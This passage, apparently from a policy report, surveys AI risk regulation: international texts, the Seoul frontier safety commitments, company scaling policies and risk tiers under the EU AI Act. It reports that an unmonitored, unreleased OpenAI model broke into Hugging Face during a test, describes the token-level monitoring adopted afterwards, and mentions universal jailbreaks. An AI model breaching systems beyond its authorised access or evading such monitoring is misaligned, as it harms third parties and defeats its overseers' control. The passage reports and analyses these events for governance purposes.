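In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that join must adopt or maintain measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks" to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa trace part of the treaty's preparation to the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which gave the committee responsible a proposed framework for assessing AI systems. The treaty allows measures to vary with the severity and probability of harm, but it has no fixed risk tiers.

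The United Nations took up risk language in stages. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that an advisory body's interim report of December 2023 listed risk management frameworks among the things international institutions should help develop and harmonise. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that encourages "risk monitoring and management" throughout a system's life. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed that September, endorses a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI without setting out tiers or a management process. Unlike these texts, the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 included thresholds for intolerable risk.

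Later documents put more emphasis on evidence, adoption and business conduct. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The panel's job is to inform governments rather than classify systems. The G7's 2025 statement on AI concentrated on helping public bodies and small firms use the technology, while the OECD began publishing companies' reports on how they apply the Hiroshima Code. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) promises to support AI's opportunities while "addressing risks of adverse impacts". The guidance applies to AI the due diligence that the OECD had long asked of multinational companies.

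| Date | Text | Key words | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles | "systematic risk management approach" | Management cycle |
| February 2020 | European Commission White Paper | "risk-based approach" | Two tiers |
| April 2021 | AI Act proposal | "clearly defined risk-based approach" | Four tiers and a management cycle |
| December 2022 | Trade and Technology Council roadmap | "pursuing risk-based approaches" | Adjective and NIST's four functions |
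| January 2023 | NIST framework | "govern, map, measure, and manage AI risks" | Management cycle |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Code | "in line with a risk-based approach" | Adjective and management cycle |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | "risk monitoring and management" | Management cycle |
| May 2024 | OECD principles, revised | "systematic risk management approach" | Management cycle, with more risks |
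| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation" | Management cycle |
| September 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" | Adjective only |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel | "opportunities, risks and impacts" | Neither tiers nor a cycle |
| 2026 | OECD due diligence guidance | "addressing risks of adverse impacts" | Management cycle, as due diligence |

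### Borrowing and common ancestors

Similar wording is weak evidence that one body copied another. Thousands of organisations already used the vocabulary of ISO 31000, so two committees could write about identifying and reducing risks without reading each other's drafts. An acknowledgement or an unusual phrase shared by two texts is better evidence.

Much of the resemblance between NIST's framework and the ISO standards on AI comes from shared sources. INCITS, an American committee on information technology standards, compared them in crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework with those of another. Its *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* states that NIST's framework and two ISO standards were "developed independently with some shared foundations", namely an earlier ISO standard on AI terms. Its *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023*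 matches NIST's Govern function with ISO's clauses on leadership, responsibilities and resources. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and NIST also drew on ISO 31000, so neither needed to copy the other.

Crosswalks, which compare one framework with another, help spread risk language, but they reveal little about its origins because they are usually written after both frameworks exist. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists comparisons with frameworks from Singapore, Japan and South Korea, dated between October 2023 and May 2025, as well as others from Microsoft and a software industry group. NIST does not endorse every framework on the list. A company that already follows NIST's framework can use a crosswalk to see what else it must do in Japan, which gives governments a reason to keep their terms compatible. NIST's *Crosswalk* with the OECD principles and the proposed AI Act, published on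 the same day as NIST's framework, compares qualities such as safety, accuracy and security, but matching terms do not mean that the documents impose similar duties.

There is also direct evidence that instruments borrowed from one another. American officials brought NIST's four functions into the transatlantic roadmap, and the Hiroshima Code adopted market terms from the EU. Ideas also moved from international texts into national ones. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, Japan put the Hiroshima principles directly into its *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024. The EU borrowed too. The final AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, in places word for word. *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, presents even the 2021 proposal for the Act as an example of ethical norms on AI spreading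 into law.

The OECD's earlier date does not rule out European influence, because European officials took part in the discussions. The European Commission stated in its White Paper that the EU had been "closely involved" in developing the OECD principles, and that its own expert group had worked with non-EU organisations and government observers. The Commission had an interest in this account, since it also said it would try to export European values, but the OECD's process makes the claim plausible. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. When members of such a group agree on wording and then use it in their own countries, it is hard to tell which government influenced which.

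The case for EU leadership is strongest for risk tiers. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, describes the expectation of a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide so they can keep selling in Europe. That could spread the AI Act's requirements without any other government adopting its wording. A few legislatures also moved in the same direction. In Canada, for example, the government proposed special duties for "high-impact" systems in 2022, although the bill lapsed in January 2025. Yet none of the OECD, G7, Council of Europe or UN texts in the table adopted the EU's four tiers. In 2025, Habuka and Socol de la Osa were still recommending that the G7 categorise systems by their potential for harm, with the Act as a possible model.

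The risk-management cycle and the adjective "risk-based" spread more easily than tiers or bans because governments could accept them without changing their laws. Tiers require someone to decide which uses belong in each category, and bans require an authority to enforce them. The OECD and the G7 have no power to do either. The lack of bans in their texts is therefore poor evidence that risk language discourages restraint. The same governments might not have agreed to stricter terms even if they had described AI as a threat.

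## What did companies promise in Seoul about intolerable risk?

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below a limit that each company would set for itself. The promise appears in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text that the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit they hosted in Seoul. Nine of the companies were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the total later reached twenty companies, three of them Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

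### A conditional promise to stop

Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. These assessments cover what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. Each company must also set risk thresholds, stated levels of capability or risk beyond which it must add safeguards or stop. Under the commitments, a threshold marks the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".

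A company that reaches a threshold may continue only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can achieve this. The rule has two parts:

continue if: residual risk < threshold

stop if: no available mitigation makes residual risk < threshold

Suppose a company decides not to release its model if it would raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point. Its tests suggest that the model would raise the chance by 5 points without safeguards. The company may release the model if filters and monitoring cut that increase to 0.5 points, but must hold it back if the best available safeguards cut it only to 2. If the company had set its limit at 3 points, it could release the model with those same safeguards.

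The companies promised restraint in the language of risk management. Their promise is fairly strict by the test that separates precaution from ordinary trade-offs, because a company cannot use a model's profits or benefits to excuse a breach. It is less strict about uncertainty. Signatories must monitor how close a model is to a threshold, but they need not leave a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong. They may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons, and the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

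The cyberattack example uses a limit on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish such limits from capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do to count as too dangerous. They consider limits on risk more principled because these directly set how much risk is too much. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to test. An evaluator can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended computer, but estimating how many extra attacks would follow requires assumptions about criminals, defenders and the police.

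The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting rules as "if-then commitments", under which a company takes certain steps if a model reaches a certain capability. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many company frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible effects in the world. A company can therefore know that a model has crossed a threshold without knowing how much risk that involves.

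### From test to decision at Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has applied *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) since 8 July 2026. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds, on chemical and biological weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

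| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Staff, and sometimes outside testers, examine how much help the model gives | Anthropic's subject experts |
| Threshold | The experts judge whether that help is significant | The same experts, in a draft Risk Report |
| Safeguards | Filters block dangerous requests, trusted users get special access, and security measures protect the model from theft | Anthropic's staff; the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy |
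| Residual risk | The experts estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | The experts draft; other staff criticise |
| Development or release | Executives accept or reject the assessment and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the decision | They must approve the report only in special cases |

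Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Nobody outside the company has to approve a release. Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information, although the Trust can request a review at other times. The people who make the final decision therefore know the model well but also run a business that earns money from releasing it.

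### Who published a framework?

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three of the sixteen signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before Seoul. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect, although companies were also preparing for new laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices met Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

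*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that, as of late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise to publish, including all three Chinese companies. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: the three Chinese companies, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing practices but included no plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

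A published framework may also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low. The researchers took their standards partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its word.

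The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not explain how it had defined its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company kept a list of worrying capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations. Keeping the list secret is reasonable, since the details could help someone build a weapon. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, and without an explanation the public cannot judge whether Anthropic's are sensible.

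### What happened when models reached thresholds

Several companies have reported models at or near a threshold. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released as a preview in March 2025, had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Tech Policy Press reported that these included defences against theft of the model and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects. OpenAI announced more testing, stronger safeguards and tighter security in June 2025, as its models approached a threshold for biology.

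GPT-6 Astra is the most serious case so far. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

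In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Around the same time, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI paused some training and made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

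On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had greatly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also restricted those tools and acknowledged that this would prevent some businesses and public agencies from using them for defence.

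OpenAI's release of Astra is compatible with the Seoul promise, which allows any capability if mitigations keep the risk tolerable. It also shows that a "Critical" rating, the highest in the company's framework, requires stronger safeguards but does not rule out release. OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were sufficient, weeks after it had misjudged another model. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

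### Looser promises and tighter procedures

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and OpenAI has revised its framework too. These revisions have tightened some commitments and loosened others.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Allows six months instead of three between full assessments; drops a fixed sixfold safety buffer | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
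| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adds reports on whether safeguards work |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stops requiring its current security level to resist sophisticated insiders | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops its promise to limit risk whatever rivals do | Adds regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
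| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Guarantees unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Must disclose when it has removed material from a public report |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | None | Requires monitoring of its most capable training runs |

The February 2026 change matters most for restraint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It now says it cannot make such a commitment alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit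 the public.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing. It makes no firm promise about the case that worries many people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind, although the Seoul text has no exception for that case.

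The policy now also allows arguments from marginal risk, meaning the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − total risk without it

Suppose the models of several companies together create a 4% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and one more model would raise it to 4.2%, a marginal risk of only 0.2 percentage points. Every company can make the same calculation about its own model, so the total can keep rising even though no single model adds much. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. If the company's decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it, and if the industry's total risk is high, the company must also explain what it has done to seek regulation. But the company now weighs risks against benefits and against competitors' behaviour, which moves its policy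 away from precaution and closer to what security scholars call normal politics.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safety. A company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them in time. A promise that depends on what competitors do provides a weaker incentive, because the company may be able to continue the project without the protections.

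The research centre GovAI takes a more favourable view of the revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the new reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable, but it also supports the case for regulation, because if competition prevents even a willing company from promising to stop, voluntary promises will be least reliable when competition is strongest.

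### Have developers replaced stricter standards with their own?

Some critics think companies should not set these thresholds themselves. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have replaced established safety thresholds with weaker ones of their own, and call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry.

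Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, held that engineers should estimate how much harm a technology could cause, while society decides how much to accept. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts did both. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers.

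Engineers can turn a limit of this kind into requirements for equipment. Under one common scale, the Safety Integrity Levels, a protective system at the lowest level may fail in up to 10% of the cases when it is needed, and one at the highest level in no more than 0.01%. Suppose a plant overheats once every ten years and only an automatic shutdown prevents an accident. At the lowest level, the shutdown could fail about once a century:

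0.1 overheatings a year × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year

At the highest level, the equipment would fail at most about once in 100,000 years. An inspector can compare its record and design with these numbers.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the frontier companies' frameworks. For example, a company may promise to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. They also object to how companies use the term "safety case". In older industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety limit in a particular setting. They say that Google DeepMind instead used safety cases to produce the targets themselves, which lets the developer choose the limits its own system must meet. They worry most about military use, because a buyer who hears familiar engineering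 terms may assume that a model meets standards nobody has applied to it.

Later evidence supports much of this. Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments too vague to check. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice between April and July 2026 and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below their own thresholds.

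The claim that the new thresholds are weaker is harder to prove. Without a number, nobody can verify a company's limit or tell whether it accepts more risk than a nuclear regulator would. The Seoul signatories also had no earlier limit to replace, because no authority had set one for general-purpose models. "Replaced" is a fair word for what might happen if an army bought a model on the strength of a company's framework, since established military standards do exist. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss fears about models' dangerous capabilities as speculative, which is hard to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face.

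Defenders of the commitments can reply that before Seoul no international text on AI contained a promise by developers to stop. The OECD had asked for risk management. The G7 had told companies not to develop or deploy advanced systems that posed unacceptable risks, but did not require them to say what their limits were or what they would do on reaching them. The British government called the commitments a "historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of their own, but the commitments extended the idea to companies that had made no such promise.

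The reply is convincing against the charge that Seoul lowered an existing standard, but it does not address the objection that the wrong people set the limits. Even supporters wanted more than a voluntary promise. Tech Monitor quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at the time as calling the commitments "an important step forward" but saying that regulation would have to accompany them. The signatories had agreed to take advice from their home governments when setting thresholds. A government that wanted the public to decide how much risk is acceptable could begin by proposing a numerical limit, though it would need a law to make companies comply.

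## Can AI be sorted by use when one model has many uses?

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by what the provider sells them to do. This suits a product with one use, but a general-purpose model has many, and an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks using other software, may be given a new task every day. The thresholds that companies promised in Seoul depend instead on what a model can do, whatever people use it for.

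The Act distinguishes models from systems, and its tiers apply to systems. A model is the trained program, such as GPT-6 Astra. A system is the product a company builds around a model, with an interface, instructions and often other software.

### Two routes to the high-risk tier

AI can be high-risk because it is part of a dangerous product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions for this product-safety route. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU's listed product laws, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that controls a pacemaker meets both conditions.

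The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this route in July 2026. Under the regulation, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient has no such function. When the European Parliament announced the deal, it added the qualification that these features avoid the high-risk duties if their failure would not endanger health or safety.

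The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only the listed uses count, and the Commission can change the list only under conditions set by the Act. In education, the listed uses include deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned and watching for cheating. As with CV screening, human supervision does not change the tier.

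A provider can claim an exemption from Annex III if its system performs one of four minor tasks. The examples below come from the European Commission.

| Exempt job | Example that qualifies | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
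| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant law | Recommending a decision in the case |

The provider judges whether its system qualifies for an exemption, subject to supervision by the authorities. The provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour. For instance, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters.

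### One model in four tiers

Classification by purpose works if somebody knows the system's use before it goes on sale, the system changes little afterwards, and an identifiable person or organisation puts it to that use. A pacemaker meets all three conditions. The Act covers some later changes, which general-purpose models make routine. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

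The same model can have uses in all four of the EU's risk categories. A university, for example, might buy access to one that handles text, images and video. A librarian could use it to find duplicate catalogue entries, which is minimal risk. The admissions office could use it in a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, which is limited risk. A lecturer could use it to mark final essays, which is high risk. But a dean could not legally use it to watch students' faces through their webcams and report who is bored, because the EU bans systems that infer emotions in education except for medical or safety reasons.

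In its guidelines, the European Commission proposes to classify AI systems with many uses by how their providers present them. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements or examples promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

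The provider of the university's system could therefore either accept the high-risk duties for the whole product or exclude marking, admissions and every other listed use in all its materials. Exclusion is likely to be cheaper. If the lecturer marks essays with the system anyway, the university has arguably changed the system's purpose and become its provider in law. The university would then have to document and test a product whose underlying model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

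### An agent that gets its tasks after the sale

An agent makes this method even harder to apply. A small firm might buy one for general office work. The manager has it rearrange some meetings and reply to customers, then types, "Find us a bookkeeper by Friday." The agent places an advertisement, reads 80 applications, scores them and invites five people to interviews. Evaluating candidates is on the Annex III list, but the provider never mentioned recruitment, and the manager didn't ask for scores.

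Providers must classify a system before they put it on the market, when nobody yet knows about the bookkeeper. The European Commission closes one loophole by treating agents that work together as a single system if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot split recruitment into small steps and claim an exemption for each. But someone must still have intended that purpose. Here the manager intended to hire someone, and the agent chose the method.

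If regulators treated every broadly marketed agent as high-risk from the start, they would impose duties designed for recruitment software even on a product that mostly reschedules meetings. Sorting by risk is supposed to prevent this mismatch. After the sale, the provider may also replace the agent's underlying model or connect new tools, and either change can add abilities that nobody considered when classifying it.

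### Dangers that belong to no use

Some dangers do not depend on a customer's purpose. A developer may train a model to write better software and find that it has also become good at breaking into computers. No provider would advertise that ability to the public. If a criminal exploits it, the Act treats this at most as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse, but the possibility of misuse does not make a system high-risk. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers building weapons or attacking computers.

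Harm can also happen before a system goes on sale, when the high-risk duties do not yet apply. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. The duties would also not yet apply if spies stole a model during its training.

EU legislators have gone beyond intended purpose in one case. Since 2 December 2026, they have banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider markets it for other purposes.

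Even so, according to the European Union's explanation of the ban, providers may develop the technical ability to make such images, and the restriction on them starts when they put the system on the market or into service. That timing is reasonable for images, which do most of their damage once people create and share them, but it would be too late for a model that can attack computers while it is still being trained.

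### How often is the tier unclear?

Even systems with a fairly specific purpose can be hard to classify. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, reviewed 106 business systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems came from a public library of examples and covered ten corporate functions, such as marketing, production and human resources. The review considered whether each system met the legal definition of AI, whether the proposed Act covered it, whether its use was prohibited and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

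| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

If all the unclear cases turned out to be high-risk, 58% of the systems would be in that tier. The European Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The classifications varied greatly by function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, and seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

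The 40% figure is a poor measure of how much doubt remains. The reviewers worked from drafts of the Act. They did not consider the exemptions described above, according to a note on the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the results. European officials told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower tier. The sample was also illustrative rather than representative.

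Better drafting has since removed some of the doubt. The reviewers could not tell whether a company legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police, which could make its software high-risk. In its 2026 draft, the Commission says that such a company acts on its own behalf. The reviewers were also unsure what counted as a safety component, a term that legislators redefined in the Digital Omnibus.

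A larger study suggests that some doubt will persist. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups, collected from public descriptions. A language model classified them first, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

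The Commission estimated the high-risk share of applications, while the institute counted startups and gave each the tier of its riskiest use. The institute's conclusion that the high-risk share far exceeds the Commission's estimate therefore compares two different measures. If ten startups each had ten products, including one high-risk product, all ten startups would count as high-risk, although only 10% of the products were. Like the earlier reviewers, the institute left out the exemptions.

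More usefully, the institute doubts that every system has one "intended purpose". It gives the example of document analysis, which may be high-risk in human resources but low-risk in marketing. The difference affects companies' costs. A study for the Commission estimated that complying with the Act for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

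### Lists or individual assessment?

Ebers supports regulating AI by risk but argues that fixed, top-down lists of high-risk uses are not truly risk-based and lead to too much regulation in some cases and too little in others. A tool that finds duplicate records may be classed as high-risk merely because of the sector that uses it, unless its provider shows that an exemption applies. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may fall outside the high-risk tier because it is not legally a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health.

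Ebers also finds little evidence behind the lists. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations for its proposal and admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. The Act gives criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but Ebers says that no official document explains how they were applied to the original areas. He calls the outcome a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". A provider has to run a risk management system only after the law has classified its product as high-risk. In his view, providers therefore mainly reduce risks that legislators have presumed, with little assessment of whether those risks are large.

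Ebers would keep the Act and have the Commission correct it, using its powers to issue guidelines and amend the list. Ebers wants the Commission to demand better evidence and give benefits independent weight against risks. The criticism of the evidence is fair for recruitment software, which has been in use for years, but less helpful for harms that nobody has yet observed, since a regulator who waits for data on those has given up precaution. Weighing benefits separately would also bring the Act closer to the trade-offs of normal politics. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent.

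Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, offer a method for judging individual cases. They say that the Act relies on a traditional idea of risk, which they express as a ratio:

risk = hazard / safeguards

If risk is a ratio with safeguards as the denominator, doubling the safeguards halves the risk, but the ratio leaves out who might be harmed. A framework borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, addresses this by combining the hazard with exposure (who or what the harm could reach), vulnerability (how badly it would affect them) and responses (what people do about it). An assessor also looks at what drives each of these and how they interact with other risks.

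The framework can distinguish between uses that the Act would normally put in the same high-risk tier. Suppose a lecturer uses a model to mark a weekly essay exercise for 30 students and rereads any essay whose mark a student disputes. Suppose also that an exam board uses the same model to mark the final exams of 40,000 pupils, many of them writing in a second language, and allows no appeals. The hazard in both cases is a wrong mark, but exposure and vulnerability are far greater in the second, and the response is weaker.

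Novelli and colleagues then apply a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The assessor weighs the values that a system helps or harms against the burden that legal safeguards place on those values. Heavy duties might deprive the 30 students of useful feedback while protecting them from little harm, but the same duties might be well justified for the 40,000 pupils.

The paper proposes using its method to refine the Act's categories, contest a high-risk classification, and manage risk inside organisations. It describes the last two uses as likely to be the most practical, but it is based on a 2023 draft of the Act. Under the Commission's later reading of the final Act, a provider can avoid a high-risk classification under Annex III only through the four exemptions, however small the risk in its scenario. The method could still improve risk management or inform the Commission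 when it revises the Annex III list.

Risk assessment that starts from a scenario is less suited to a model with many uses. Ten uses, five groups of people and four sets of safeguards already produce 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations. Someone must decide which of them deserve attention, and none will include an ability that nobody has discovered.

### Why regulate uses at all?

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to regulate uses, because the same software can do very different amounts of harm in different settings. The appliedAI Institute compares maintenance software for factory machines, which may be low-risk, with the same approach applied to wind turbines, where it may count as part of critical infrastructure. Software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but could be high-risk if it relies on employees' personal characteristics. A rule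 for the underlying model alone would be too strict for the low-risk use or too lax for the high-risk one.

Rules about particular technologies also age quickly. Ebers criticises the lists but agrees that the law should regulate applications rather than technology, so that legislators need not keep rewriting it. In April 2021 the Commission proposed that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, a rule that suited ChatGPT when OpenAI released it 19 months later. The rules on recruitment apply whether an employer screens applicants with an old statistical program or the newest language model. Lists of uses can become outdated too, and Ebers doubts that the Commission can revise Annex III fast enough, although the Act provides for a review every year.

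This defence is strong for harms that arise when somebody uses a system, which include most of those in Annex III. It does not cover dangers that a model creates before release, or abilities that its provider never meant to sell. Rules on use can still govern the first kind of harm while other rules govern the model itself.

### From chatbots to a chapter on models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2021, a Council draft said that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. Member governments had changed their minds by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council adopted a position that would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways.

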